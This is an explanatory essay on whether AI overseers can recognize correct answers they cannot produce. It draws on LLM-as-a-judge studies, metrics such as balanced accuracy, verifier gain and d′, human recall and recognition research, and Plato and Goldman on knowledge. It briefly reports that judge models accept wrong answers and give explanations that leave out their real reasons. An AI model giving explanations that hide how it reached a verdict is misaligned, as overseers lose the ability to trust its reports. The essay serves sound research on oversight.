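# Can AI overseers recognize correct answers they cannot themselves produce?

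## What the question is and how a judge is measured

An AI overseer is a person or an AI model whose verdicts developers use to train, select or measure another model. Much of an overseer's work is deciding whether answers are correct. As models take on harder questions, overseers more often judge answers that they could not have found themselves. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI under control depend on overseers doing this well enough.

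In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026) collected questions on finance and other subjects, language models' answers to them, and human labels for whether each answer was correct. In one question, Bob is preparing his US federal tax return and plans to take the standard deduction because his itemized deductions would total only $3,000. Three human labellers marked the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o "Incorrect". Suppose the same answer goes to a judge who knows no tax law, or to a model that gets the question wrong when it tries to answer it. That judge still has to accept or reject the answer. The human labellers could also choose "Not sure", as one did for a GPT-4o answer about the two-stage discount model, a method of valuing a company's shares, which two others marked "Correct".

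The solver is the model that produces the answer, and the judge is whoever decides whether the answer is correct. Technical papers often call them the generator and the verifier.

### Judges in current use

Developers routinely have one large language model (LLM) grade another's answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces the practice to an old trade-off in evaluation. Automatic metrics that compare an answer with a fixed target cost little to run but handle open-ended text badly, while human graders understand the text but cannot keep up with the volume. A language model can follow a written rubric at machine speed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gathered 413,562 usable verdicts on a single benchmark by showing models a question, its answer options and the option another model had picked. Such verdicts inform decisions about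 which models to release. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it using rules of thumb.

Judges also supply the rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored and the model shifts towards those that score well, so a judge that accepts wrong answers trains the model to give them. The judge may be a person, as with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, noted in the 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that InstructGPT needed only about 50,000 human comparisons.

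In practice, people approve work they could not have done when they sign off on a model's code, translation or legal summary. Some of them see a machine's opinion while deciding, which can make their judgment worse. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people saw a system's assessment first and then confirmed or changed it. They usually agreed with the system, even when it was wrong.

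### Recall and recognition

Many people hesitate when asked to name the capital of Australia, but some of them will confirm at once that it is Canberra if they see the name. Producing an answer from the question alone is called recall, and telling a correct answer from a wrong one on seeing it is called recognition.

Recognizing a correct answer includes rejecting wrong ones. Someone who accepts Canberra as the capital of Australia, but would also have accepted Sydney, has not recognized the right answer. Researchers therefore include foils, which are wrong answers used to test whether the judge rejects them. Sydney is a good foil because it is the better-known city, so a judge may accept it out of familiarity, the mere sense of having met something before.

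A judge can also check some answers by working backward from them. Another item in the *No Free Labels* collection asks for the yield to maturity of a three-year bond that pays a 3.50% annual coupon and trades at 102.55. Finding the yield takes trial and error or a financial calculator. A judge given the answer 2.6% can discount the three payments at that rate, add them up to about 102.57, and conclude that the answer is right to one decimal place. A judge who does not know the tax rules cannot check an answer about Bob's tax return this way.

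The question is when a judge can recognize a correct answer that it cannot produce. A judge can reach the right verdict by luck, or because the answer looks familiar or is well written, but such a verdict gives little assurance that the judge will be right about the next answer.

### The measures

To measure a judge, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not see. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 language models and nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Each judge received the question and a solver's answer, but no reference answer to compare it with, and was told to act as a teacher evaluating a student. It reasoned in writing and then gave a one-word verdict, correct or incorrect.

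Two rates describe such a judge. The true positive rate (called sensitivity in medical testing) is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (specificity) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Either rate means little alone, since a judge that accepts everything has a perfect true positive rate and a true negative rate of zero.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that ignores the answer scores 0.5 however often it says yes, because saying yes more often raises the first share and lowers the second by the same amount.

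Precision is the share of accepted answers that are in fact correct. It depends on the solver as well as on the judge. If *s* is the solver's accuracy, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, then

precision = (*s* × TPR) / (*s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × (1 − TNR)).

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain, which is precision minus *s*. Precision is the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts, and *s* is the solver's accuracy without a judge.

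### A worked example

Take 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the truth on 72 + 8 = 80 of the 100 answers, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a judge that accepts every answer unread. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two. A judge that accepts everything gets 0.5, and this judge gets (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. Of the 84 answers it accepts, 72 are correct, so its precision is 85.7%, a gain of 5.7 points over accepting everything. Its rejections are less reliable, since half of the 16 answers it rejects are correct.

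The more often a solver is right, the higher the plain accuracy of a judge that accepts every answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions, where a rater who accepts everything scores 90%. Similarly, when violations are rare, a judge can score well on plain accuracy while missing many of them. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. A judge that never reported a violation would have had a higher plain accuracy than either, at about 0.92.

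Balanced accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but an overseer who approves code for a hospital may care far more about wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. If so, the overseer should look at the true negative rate directly.

A developer also cannot tell from balanced accuracy how much a judge will help. Suppose the judge in the example keeps its two rates but is used with a solver that is right half the time. Precision is then 60% and the gain is 10 points. With a solver that is right 95% of the time, the gain falls to 1.6 points, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.65. In practice the rates also shift with the solver, so a judge's score on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

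Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain for rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of solver and judge, with up to ten attempts per question, and found that it predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. But the prediction holds only if the solver's answers vary between attempts. If the solver in the example gave the same 20 wrong answers every time, trying again would change nothing, and a user could get the 5.7 points only by leaving the rejected questions unanswered. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, account for this by treating each question separately. They draw 64 answers from the solver for each question, compute the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts, and average over questions. Where the judge rejects all 64,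 they use the solver's unaided rate.

The same two rates determine the accuracy a judge reports when it is used to measure a model instead of filtering its answers. The judge in the example accepts 84 answers out of 100, so a developer who trusted its verdicts would report 84% accuracy for a solver that is right 80% of the time. A weaker solver that is right 60% of the time would score 78%, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as 6. Collot and colleagues derive the general rule that the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.3 here. This quantity is called Youden's *J*, and it is balanced accuracy on a different scale. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs written by language models, uses it in percentage form, so always giving the same verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

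A developer who knows both rates can correct the distortion. Subtracting the 0.6 rate of wrong acceptances from 0.84 and dividing by 0.3 recovers 0.8. To learn the rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction is only as reliable as the human labels, and there may be no such sample for questions that no available person can settle.

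Studies also differ in how they handle cases where the judge gives no usable verdict. Lu and colleagues discard outputs without a clearly marked answer, Zhou and colleagues count an invalid verdict as half an acceptance, and *VerifierBench* gives it no credit. These choices can cause small differences between published scores.

### Two opposed expectations

A common view is that judging is easier than producing, so a weak judge is enough. Leike listed "evaluation is easier than generation" among his five reasons for optimism about aligning AI, and one of his examples was that shoppers compare smartphones they could never build. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* makes a similar point about websites. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind one like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Both writers also list tasks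 for which judging is not easier. If it is easier for the questions that matter for safety, people could supervise models well beyond their own ability.

The opposing view is that a judge can evaluate answers only as well as it can solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues say this assumption underlies the common practice of using the strongest available model as the judge, and they cite several studies in which judging improved with the judge's ability to answer. On this view, a judge with no easier way to check an answer has to work out its own and compare the two. When its own answer is wrong, it will reject correct answers and accept any that share its mistake.

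Some recent results suggest that judging can be harder than answering. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers with the passage still in view. On three of four benchmarks, the models were more accurate at answering than at judging. On plain accuracy, a model that accepted all its own answers would score exactly as well at judging as it had at answering, so a lower score is worse than accepting everything. The abstract of *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar shortfall across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, with judges better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones.

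The two views differ most on questions the judge cannot answer itself. If judging is easier than solving, balanced accuracy on those questions should stay well above 0.5. If judging depends on solving, it should fall to about 0.5, or lower where the judge and solver make the same mistakes. An average over all questions can hide this difference. Suppose a judge can solve 70% of the questions in a test, judges every answer to those correctly, and flips a coin on the rest. If both groups have the same share of correct answers, its balanced accuracy is 0.85, even though it does no better than chance on the questions it cannot solve.

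## Recognition, recall and familiarity in human memory

An influential theory of memory in the early 1970s resembled the view that judging is easier than answering. It treated recognition as one of the steps of recall, which implied that people could recognize anything they could recall. Experiments soon found people who recalled things they could not recognize, and the explanations proposed for this result are relevant to when seeing an answer helps.

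### Recall as search followed by recognition

Koriat (2000) quotes someone who was trying to remember the name of a street. A friend's surname, Cellier, came to mind first, then the friend's first name, Emil, and then the name of Emil's wife, Hilda. The person immediately recognized Hilda as the street's name.

John Anderson and Gordon Bower published a theory of this kind for word lists in 1972 and summarized it in *A propositional theory of recognition memory* (1974). On their account, a person recalling a list searches long-term memory by following associations from one idea to the next. At each word, the person looks for a record that ties it to the list, such as a memory that the word appeared in red or came just before "cat". If the record is good enough, the person reports the word. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies the word, so the person skips the search and only checks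 for such a record.

The probability of recalling a word is therefore the probability that the search finds it, multiplied by the probability that the person recognizes it once found. Suppose the search finds 60% of the words, and the person recognizes 80% of words, whether the search found them or the test supplied them. Recall is then 48% and recognition is 80%. Recall could equal recognition if the search found every word, but it could never be higher. Anderson and Bower supported the two-step account with their own experiments, in which the search improved while recognition got worse.

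### Words that people recalled but did not recognize

Endel Tulving had already reported an exception in *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968). He had 16 students learn 48 word pairs, such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT, until they could twice in a row supply the second word of every pair when shown the first. The students then got a sheet with the 48 second words mixed among 48 new ones and, with no time limit, checked off those they had learned. On average, they missed 4.6 of the 48 words, although they had just produced all of them from memory, and checked fewer than one new word.

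Tulving and Donald Thomson found a far larger effect in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the four stages of the experiment:

1. Participants studied pairs of loosely related words, such as whisky–WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals, and the experimenters told them that the other word might help them later.
2. They saw a new word with a strong link to the target, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind. Often one of these was "water".
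3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they recognized as targets from the first stage.
4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the word that went with it.

Participants recalled 63% of the targets in the last stage, but in the third stage they had recognized only 24% of the targets they had written down. The two percentages have different bases because participants could circle only targets they had already written. Even so, the results for single words are hard to reconcile with the 1972 theory. Between 13 and 21 participants wrote down each of the words COLD, LIGHT, HIGH, SHORT and WATER, and none of them recognized the word as a target.

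Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works only if the person stored it along with the word, so a person who studied WATER as something to drink with whisky has no memory that links it to lakes. Hannon and Craik tested this with cues whose meanings either matched or clashed between the first two stages. When both cues were opposites of the target, as with "groom" and then "man" for WOMAN, participants recognized 53% of the targets they wrote down. When the first cue was an opposite and the second was similar in meaning, they recognized 32%. But they recognized 46% both when a similar cue came before an opposite and when both cues were similar, so a clash of meaning explains only part of the failure.

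Anderson and Bower kept their theory but added a step. They proposed that people store memories about a word's meaning, not the word itself, so someone taking a recognition test must first get from the printed word to the right meaning. In a 1970 experiment they cited, people who had studied "strawberry jam" were much worse at recognizing "jam" when it appeared in "traffic jam". In this account, recognition still requires no search through memory, but it can fail where recall succeeds if the person thinks of the wrong meaning.

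Paul Muter extended the question to general knowledge, which is closer to what a judge of answers needs. Muter (1978) asked 54 people to pick out the famous surnames from a list, then to recall the surnames from cues. They had failed to recognize 53.4% of the names they later recalled. In a follow-up, *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (1984), Muter compared common surnames such as Cooper with rare ones such as Kierkegaard. The cue for Cooper was "Author of The Last of the Mohicans: James Fenimore". The 24 students failed to recognize about 35% of the common names they could recall, but only 1.4% of the rare ones, which amounted to two failures (Atatürk and Curie).

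Muter took this as support for the revised theory. Someone who reads "Cooper" on a list may think of a neighbor, while someone who reads "Kierkegaard" can think of only one person. Tulving's idea that cue and memory must overlap could also fit the result, but it doesn't explain why rare names should differ from common ones.

A judge normally sees the question together with the answer, which removes much of the difficulty. A judge asked whether James Fenimore Cooper wrote *The Last of the Mohicans* will not think of the neighbor. Tulving held that recall cannot beat recognition when both tests offer the same cues, so people who saw ACHE beside TOOTH would have recognized it at least as often as they recalled it. He called this a safe conclusion but did not test it in that experiment. Ozubko (2021) found recognition failures even with the cues present. Recordings of brain activity suggested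 that in such cases people may have guessed the word by association, saying "ache" on seeing "tooth" without remembering that they had studied the pair.

### Recollection and familiarity

Unlike the theories described so far, which treat recognition as a single kind of check, dual-process accounts divide it into recollection and familiarity. Recollection brings back details of an earlier encounter, such as where it happened or what came next. Familiarity is only the sense that the encounter happened. The psychologist George Mandler gave the example of someone who sees a man on a bus and feels sure of having met him, but cannot say where until remembering that he is the butcher from the supermarket.

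Larry Jacoby and Mark Dallas published some of the best-known evidence in 1981. *Larry Jacoby* (Roediger, 2026) describes the first of their six experiments. Students saw a series of words and answered a question about each one's spelling (does it contain an *a*?), sound (does it rhyme with "bear"?) or meaning (is it found in a house?). One of the two tests that followed was ordinary recognition. In the other, the words flashed up for about 35 milliseconds and the students tried to read them.

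| Question, where the answer was yes | Words recognized | Gain in reading flashed words |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 51% | 13 points |
| Rhyme | 72% | 17 points |
| Meaning | 95% | 15 points |

The gain is measured against new words, 65% of which the students could read. Thinking about a word's meaning nearly doubled recognition but made almost no difference to how easily students read the word later. Every studied word became easier to read, however shallow the question about it had been. Jacoby and Dallas suggested that recognition has two bases: this ease of processing, which arises automatically, and a deliberate search of memory.

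In 1983 Jacoby showed that the way students studied words could have opposite effects on two tests, one of recognizing the words and one of reading them when they were flashed. Each student read some words alone, read others after their opposites (such as "cold" after "hot"), and had to produce the rest from their opposites without seeing them. Students were best at recognizing the words they had produced. The order reversed on the flash test, where students could read 82% of the words they had seen alone, 75% of those they had seen after an opposite and 67% of those they had produced, compared with 60% of new words. A single memory strength could not explain both results, because it would have to be both higher and lower for produced words than for words read alone. But reading a flashed word is not a recognition judgment, so the experiment does not prove that recognition itself has two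 parts.

In an experiment that Jacoby and three colleagues published in 1989, people read a list of names, none of them famous, and later judged which names in a longer list were famous. Right after reading, they could recollect that a name came from the first list and so dismiss it. A day later, much of that recollection had gone but the familiarity remained. They called more of the old names famous than of comparable new ones, because they mistook familiarity from the earlier reading for knowledge that the person was famous.

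Another method is to ask people what recognizing an item feels like. Gardiner (1988) used Tulving's technique, in which people mark each recognized item "R" if they consciously remember meeting it and "K" if they just know that they did. Studying the meaning of a word raised the number of "remember" responses and left "know" responses about the same. Andrew Yonelinas reviewed thirty years of such work in 2002 and concluded that familiarity is faster than recollection, and that distraction during study harms recollection more than familiarity.

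Recollection can also be false. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had people study lists such as "bed, rest, awake", in which every word was related to a missing word, here "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time, and many later said they remembered hearing it. Tekin (2020), in *Recognition memory*, treats such false remembering as a problem for using reported experience to measure memory. Trusting a judge because the judge can describe in vivid detail having met the answer before raises the same problem.

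Critics of dual-process accounts reply that one process is enough. Wayne Donaldson argued in 1996 that people have a single sense of how strong a memory is, and say "remember" when that strength passes a high threshold and "know" when it passes only a lower one. John Dunn showed in 2004 that a model of this kind fits much of the evidence from remember/know experiments. The dispute continues, but it matters less for judging answers than for the theory of memory, because on either account an answer can feel right for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

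### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

The single-strength account borrows from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to describe how an observer detects a faint signal in noise. The theory assumes that every item gives the observer some amount of evidence. Correct answers give more on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a cutoff and accepts any item with evidence above it. With a lower cutoff, the observer accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

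The hit rate is the true positive rate under another name, and the false alarm rate is one minus the true negative rate. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the evidence from correct and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, *d′* is the distance between their centers, which does not depend on where the observer puts the cutoff.

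Compare a lenient judge with a strict one, each looking at 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.25 | −1.04 |
| *d′* | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Answers accepted | 130 | 85 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 69% | 82% |

The two judges are almost equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The lenient judge accepts 40 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones, while the strict judge accepts 15 wrong answers and rejects 30 correct ones. A developer who wants the lenient judge to accept fewer wrong answers could raise its cutoff, without finding a judge that is better at telling the answers apart.

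Balanced accuracy does not separate a judge's ability to discriminate from its cutoff as cleanly as *d′* does. It is 0.75 for the lenient judge and 0.775 for the strict one, but it drops for a judge with an extreme cutoff. A judge with a *d′* of 1.5 who accepts 99% of correct answers will also accept about 80% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. With a cutoff midway between the two curves, the same judge would reach 0.77. A judge with a balanced accuracy near 0.5 can therefore still have some ability to discriminate.

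Hit rates alone can also hide a difference in performance. In Muter's second experiment, the students recognized 46% of the famous common names and 47% of the famous rare ones, but they also circled 14.9% of the non-famous common names and only 5.4% of the non-famous rare ones. For the group as a whole, *d′* was about 0.9 for common names and 1.5 for rare ones.

Experimenters can remove most of the cutoff's effect on the result by using forced choice, in which the judge sees a correct and a wrong answer side by side and has to pick one. Lenient and strict judges then both pick whichever answer has more evidence behind it. The theory predicts that the proportion of correct choices will have a z-score of *d′* divided by the square root of 2, which gives about 86% for both judges in the table. A judge may still favor whichever answer comes first, so experimenters vary the order.

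Forced choice is less useful when no one knows in advance whether one of the answers is correct. A judge forced to choose between two wrong answers will pick one, and nothing in that choice shows that both are wrong. Forced choice also doesn't correct for misleading evidence. If Sydney feels more like Australia's capital than Canberra does, a judge forced to choose between them will pick Sydney.

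### Repetition and belief

Repetition is one source of misleading evidence. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977 that people believed statements more after encountering them several times, which psychologists now call the illusory truth effect. College students rated their belief in 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, while ratings of new statements did not rise. The increase occurred for both true and false statements, so repetition made the students more likely to accept a statement without helping them tell whether it was true.

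The students could not have checked most of the statements from memory. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and three colleagues tested whether knowing the facts protects people from the effect of repetition. They used statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as one that gave "sari" as the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised ratings even among people who showed on a separate test that they knew the right answer. The researchers proposed that people often judge a statement by how easily it reads, without consulting what they know.

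The effect has limits. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2018 that repetition did not help a claim as absurd as the earth being a perfect square. Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in 2020 that rating a statement's accuracy when they first saw it protected people from the effect later, but only if they had the relevant knowledge. An overseer that judges answers beyond its own ability often lacks that knowledge.

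### The feeling of knowing

People who cannot produce an answer often have a sense of whether they would recognize it. In 1965 Joseph Hart tested whether this sense is accurate by asking students general knowledge questions. Whenever they failed to answer, they said whether they felt they knew the answer anyway, and afterwards they took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. They picked the right answer well above chance when they had reported the feeling, and much less often when they had not.

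In Hart's experiment, people recognized correct answers that they had just failed to produce. The test was forced choice, so a habit of saying yes cannot explain the result. The experiment also suggests that a judge might be able to tell beforehand which questions it can judge. An overseer with a reliable feeling of knowing could pass the other questions to someone else.

But the feeling need not come from a memory trace of the answer. A baseball fan who cannot recall a player's name may correctly predict that it will be easy to spot, just from knowing a lot about baseball. This works when any fan could rule out the wrong names. It works less well when a wrong name would also seem plausible to a fan, and a capable solver's mistakes are likely to be plausible in this way.

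### How far this applies to models

These measures also work for models. Researchers can compute a hit rate, a false alarm rate and *d′* for anything that accepts and rejects answers, and can give a forced choice to a model as easily as to a person. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) borrow the word "recall" from research on human memory but define it by what a model outputs, so they can use it without assuming anything about how the model stores facts.

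Explanations of why people recognize more than they recall are harder to transfer to language models. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares human recall and recognition with a model's ability to state and to verify facts, and offers a reason for the gap that has no obvious human counterpart. A model giving a verdict usually chooses between two words, such as "true" and "false", while a model producing an answer picks one piece of text after another from its entire vocabulary and can go wrong at each step. A model could therefore recognize more than it recalls even if nothing in it resembled human familiarity or recollection.

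Some of these human experiments are closer to an overseer's work than others. Tulving and Thomson asked people whether a word had appeared on a list a few minutes earlier. An overseer has to say whether an answer is true, which a person can know without remembering where they learned it. Muter's surnames, Hart's questions and the repeated statements are better guides because they all concern general knowledge.

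A model's statements about its own memory are weaker evidence than its verdicts on answers. Tulving warned in 1989 against assuming that what people know, do and experience all agree, and *Tulving’s (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* returns to that warning. With people, a researcher can at least ask what they experienced and compare their reports with their behavior. A language model has learned from text in which people describe remembering things, so it can write "I remember this" whether or not it did anything like remembering. Only tests on models can show whether they too accept wrong answers because the wording is familiar.

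## When a correct verdict counts as knowledge

In Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates admits that he has no idea what virtue is, but offers to look for the answer with Meno. Meno objects that even if Socrates came across the answer, he could not recognize it: "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates restates the objection as a dilemma. People cannot inquire into what they know, because they already have the answer, or into what they do not know, because they cannot tell what to look for.

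The restatement concerns only how a search begins. Meno also asked how, at the end of a search, someone can tell whether an answer is right. A judge of other people's answers faces only this second problem.

### Knowing what an answer must be like

The usual reply is that ignorance comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes an inquirer who knows enough to recognize a correct answer but not enough to give one. Its example is a spelling dictionary, which is useless to perfect spellers and to six-year-olds, who seldom know more than the first letter of a word. Ten-year-olds can use it because they know enough of the spelling to find the right entry.

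In an example from Plato, Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests four feet and then three, but he can see that both answers are wrong because they give areas of 16 and nine square feet instead of eight. When Socrates draws a square on the diagonal of the first one, the boy works out that its area is eight. He would not have thought of the diagonal, but he knew what the area had to be and could tell whether a square had that area.

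A skeptic could say that Socrates gave the boy the answer. In *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Haslanger offers the reply that Socrates supplied options and the boy decided for himself which were correct. Plato's explanation is that the soul learned everything before birth and the boy was recollecting it. Haslanger asks how the soul learned it, and suggests that the boy may have reasoned from what he already believed.

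Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, distinguishes needing to know the thing one is looking for from needing to know something relevant to it. On a question beyond its ability, a judge can meet only the weaker requirement. The relevant knowledge must also be of the right kind. One proposal Fine lists is that an inquirer must grasp a feature that distinguishes the thing from others easily confused with it. *Meno's Paradox*, a short outline of the puzzle, gives the case of someone who does not know what a chiliagon is and so cannot say whether it has 1,000 angles or 1,001. Learning that it is a polygon would let this person reject the answer "a kind of lizard", but not choose between the two numbers.

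The boy has a true belief, but Socrates does not yet credit him with knowledge. Later in the dialogue, as Fine explains, Plato defines knowledge as true belief that a person has tied down by working out why it is true. A judge's correct verdict can fall short of knowledge in the same way.

### Five routes to the same verdict

Suppose that five people are told that the cube root of 12,167 is 23, and all five correctly accept it.

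1. The first remembers. She learned the cubes of small numbers at school and could not have produced this one, but seeing 23 next to 12,167 brings it back.
2. The second checks. He multiplies 23 × 23 × 23 and gets 12,167.
3. The third solves the problem. She knows that 20 cubed is 8,000 and 30 cubed is 27,000, and that a whole number's cube ends in 7 only if the number ends in 3. If the root is a whole number, it must be 23, which matches the answer she was given.
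4. The fourth goes by appearance. The answer came from a math teacher, with neat working, and it looked right.
5. The fifth guesses.

If the answer is 33 instead, the person who multiplies gets 35,937 and rejects it, as does the person who found 23. The one who learned the cubes will probably notice that something is wrong. The one who goes by appearance accepts it if the same teacher presents it just as neatly, and the one who guesses accepts it half the time.

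Remembering, checking and solving can all give a judge knowledge, but each can go wrong. A memory may be out of date. A check may cover too little. For example, someone who looks only at the last digit will accept 33, because 33 cubed also ends in 7. If a judge solves the problem itself, any mistake in its solution carries over into the verdict.

A judge can also combine several routes in one verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who correctly guesses that a step in his own proof is valid. He has proved the theorem but does not know that it is true. Similarly, a judge who checks nine steps of a proof and correctly guesses that the tenth is valid does not know that the proof is correct.

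Relying on a source is sometimes reasonable. A child who finds "February" in a dictionary learns how to spell it, because the child already knows that the dictionary's spellings are correct. A judge who accepts an answer because it sounds like a reference book doesn't know whether the answer came from a reliable source.

The verdict alone does not show how a judge reached it, and the judge's explanation may not either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that language models acting as judges often make consistent decisions for inconsistent reasons and leave those reasons out of their explanations.

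### Fake barns and wrong answers

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), Goldman describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside. Henry has excellent eyesight and a clear view of a barn, which he correctly identifies. But the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry doesn't know this, and he happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman expects most people to say that Henry knows he is seeing a barn, and to take it back when they hear about the facades. Yet his belief is true and his evidence is the same whether or not the facades are there.

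Goldman argues that a person knows something only if they can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant situation in which it would be false. The facades make such a situation relevant, because Henry could easily have been looking at one and would have called it a barn.

Whether a correct verdict is knowledge depends largely on which alternatives count as relevant. In *Epistemic Operators* (1970, reprinted 2016), Dretske limits the relevant alternatives to those that might have come about in the existing circumstances. Stine (1976) argues that a zoo visitor who sees a zebra can know it is a zebra without ruling out that it is a painted mule, because in "zoos of integrity" nobody needs to take that possibility seriously.

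Goldman suggests that people are more likely to treat an alternative as relevant if it is probable or close to the actual situation, or if they have just been discussing it. He does not settle whether each case has a single correct set of relevant alternatives, which leaves the theory incomplete. As a practical guide, the relevant alternatives for a judge of answers include the wrong answers the solver might well have given.

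This is why the choice of foils matters. Davidson and colleagues point out that "banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A judge can reject "banana", which few solvers would answer, just by knowing that capitals are cities. Rejecting "London" requires knowing that London is not in France, and rejecting "Lyon" requires knowing something about which French city is the capital.

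Easy wrong answers can inflate a judge's score. Suppose a judge is checking proposed answers to "What is the capital of France?" It knows that capitals are cities, so it rejects any fruit, but it flips a coin when the answer is a French city. If half the wrong answers are fruit and half are French cities, the judge rejects 75% of them on average. If they are all French cities, it rejects 50%.

A foil also has to resemble the correct answer in whatever respect the judge relies on. In Goldman's example, Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly identifies her, but Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he does not know that he is looking at Judy. Even if the twins' eyebrows differ, this doesn't help Sam, because he has never learned to tell them apart that way. Their mother can tell them apart, and Sam might learn to, so the same foil can be harder for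 one judge than for another.

A tendency to make one kind of mistake also need not stop a correct verdict from counting as knowledge. In Goldman's example, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes it is a dog. He would also mistake a wolf for a dog, but he still knows that the dachshund is a dog, since a wolf looks nothing like a dachshund. Similarly, a judge who misses errors in geometry may still know that a piece of algebra is right.

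Sam may be able to tell the twins apart without being able to say how. Michael Polanyi argued that Meno's puzzle can be solved only by appealing to such tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the puzzle can be solved without appealing to tacit knowledge. On Goldman's account, at least, a judge who cannot explain a verdict may still know that it is correct.

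### Three judges who agree

Three hypothetical judges grade the same 100 physics answers, 60 of which are correct. The first has an answer key. The second knows no physics and accepts any answer that is concise and well organized. The third works through each answer and checks the units, equations and arithmetic. The solver that wrote the answers happens to write clearly when it is right and ramble when it is wrong, so all three judges accept only the 60 correct answers, and each has a balanced accuracy of 1.

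A new solver also gets 60 of the 100 questions right, but it writes every answer clearly. The judge that relies on style accepts all 100 answers, so its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. The other judges do better, within limits.

| Judge | New solver, same questions | New solver, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Holds an answer key | Still right | Has no key to use |
| Reads for style | Accepts everything | Accepts everything |
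| Checks the physics | Right if the checks cover the new solver's mistakes | Right if the checks cover the new solver's mistakes |

The judge with the key also has to recognize a correct answer in a different form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. The judge who checks the work could fail if the old solver made only arithmetic mistakes and the new one starts from the wrong equation. A judge who had only needed to check arithmetic would miss this mistake unless they also checked the equations.

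The judge who reads for style was right about the old solver through a coincidence similar to one Goldman describes. Sam hits his head and, without realizing it, will from then on identify someone as Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. That same day, Judy happens to develop one. Sam can now tell Judy from her twin, but Goldman doubts that Sam knows which is which, because he came to use the mole by accident. Goldman adds a requirement that the habit behind a belief have an "appropriate genesis", but admits that he cannot say exactly what this involves.

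### Tests that separate the routes

Researchers can find out more about how a judge reaches its verdicts by changing the answers and seeing which verdicts change.

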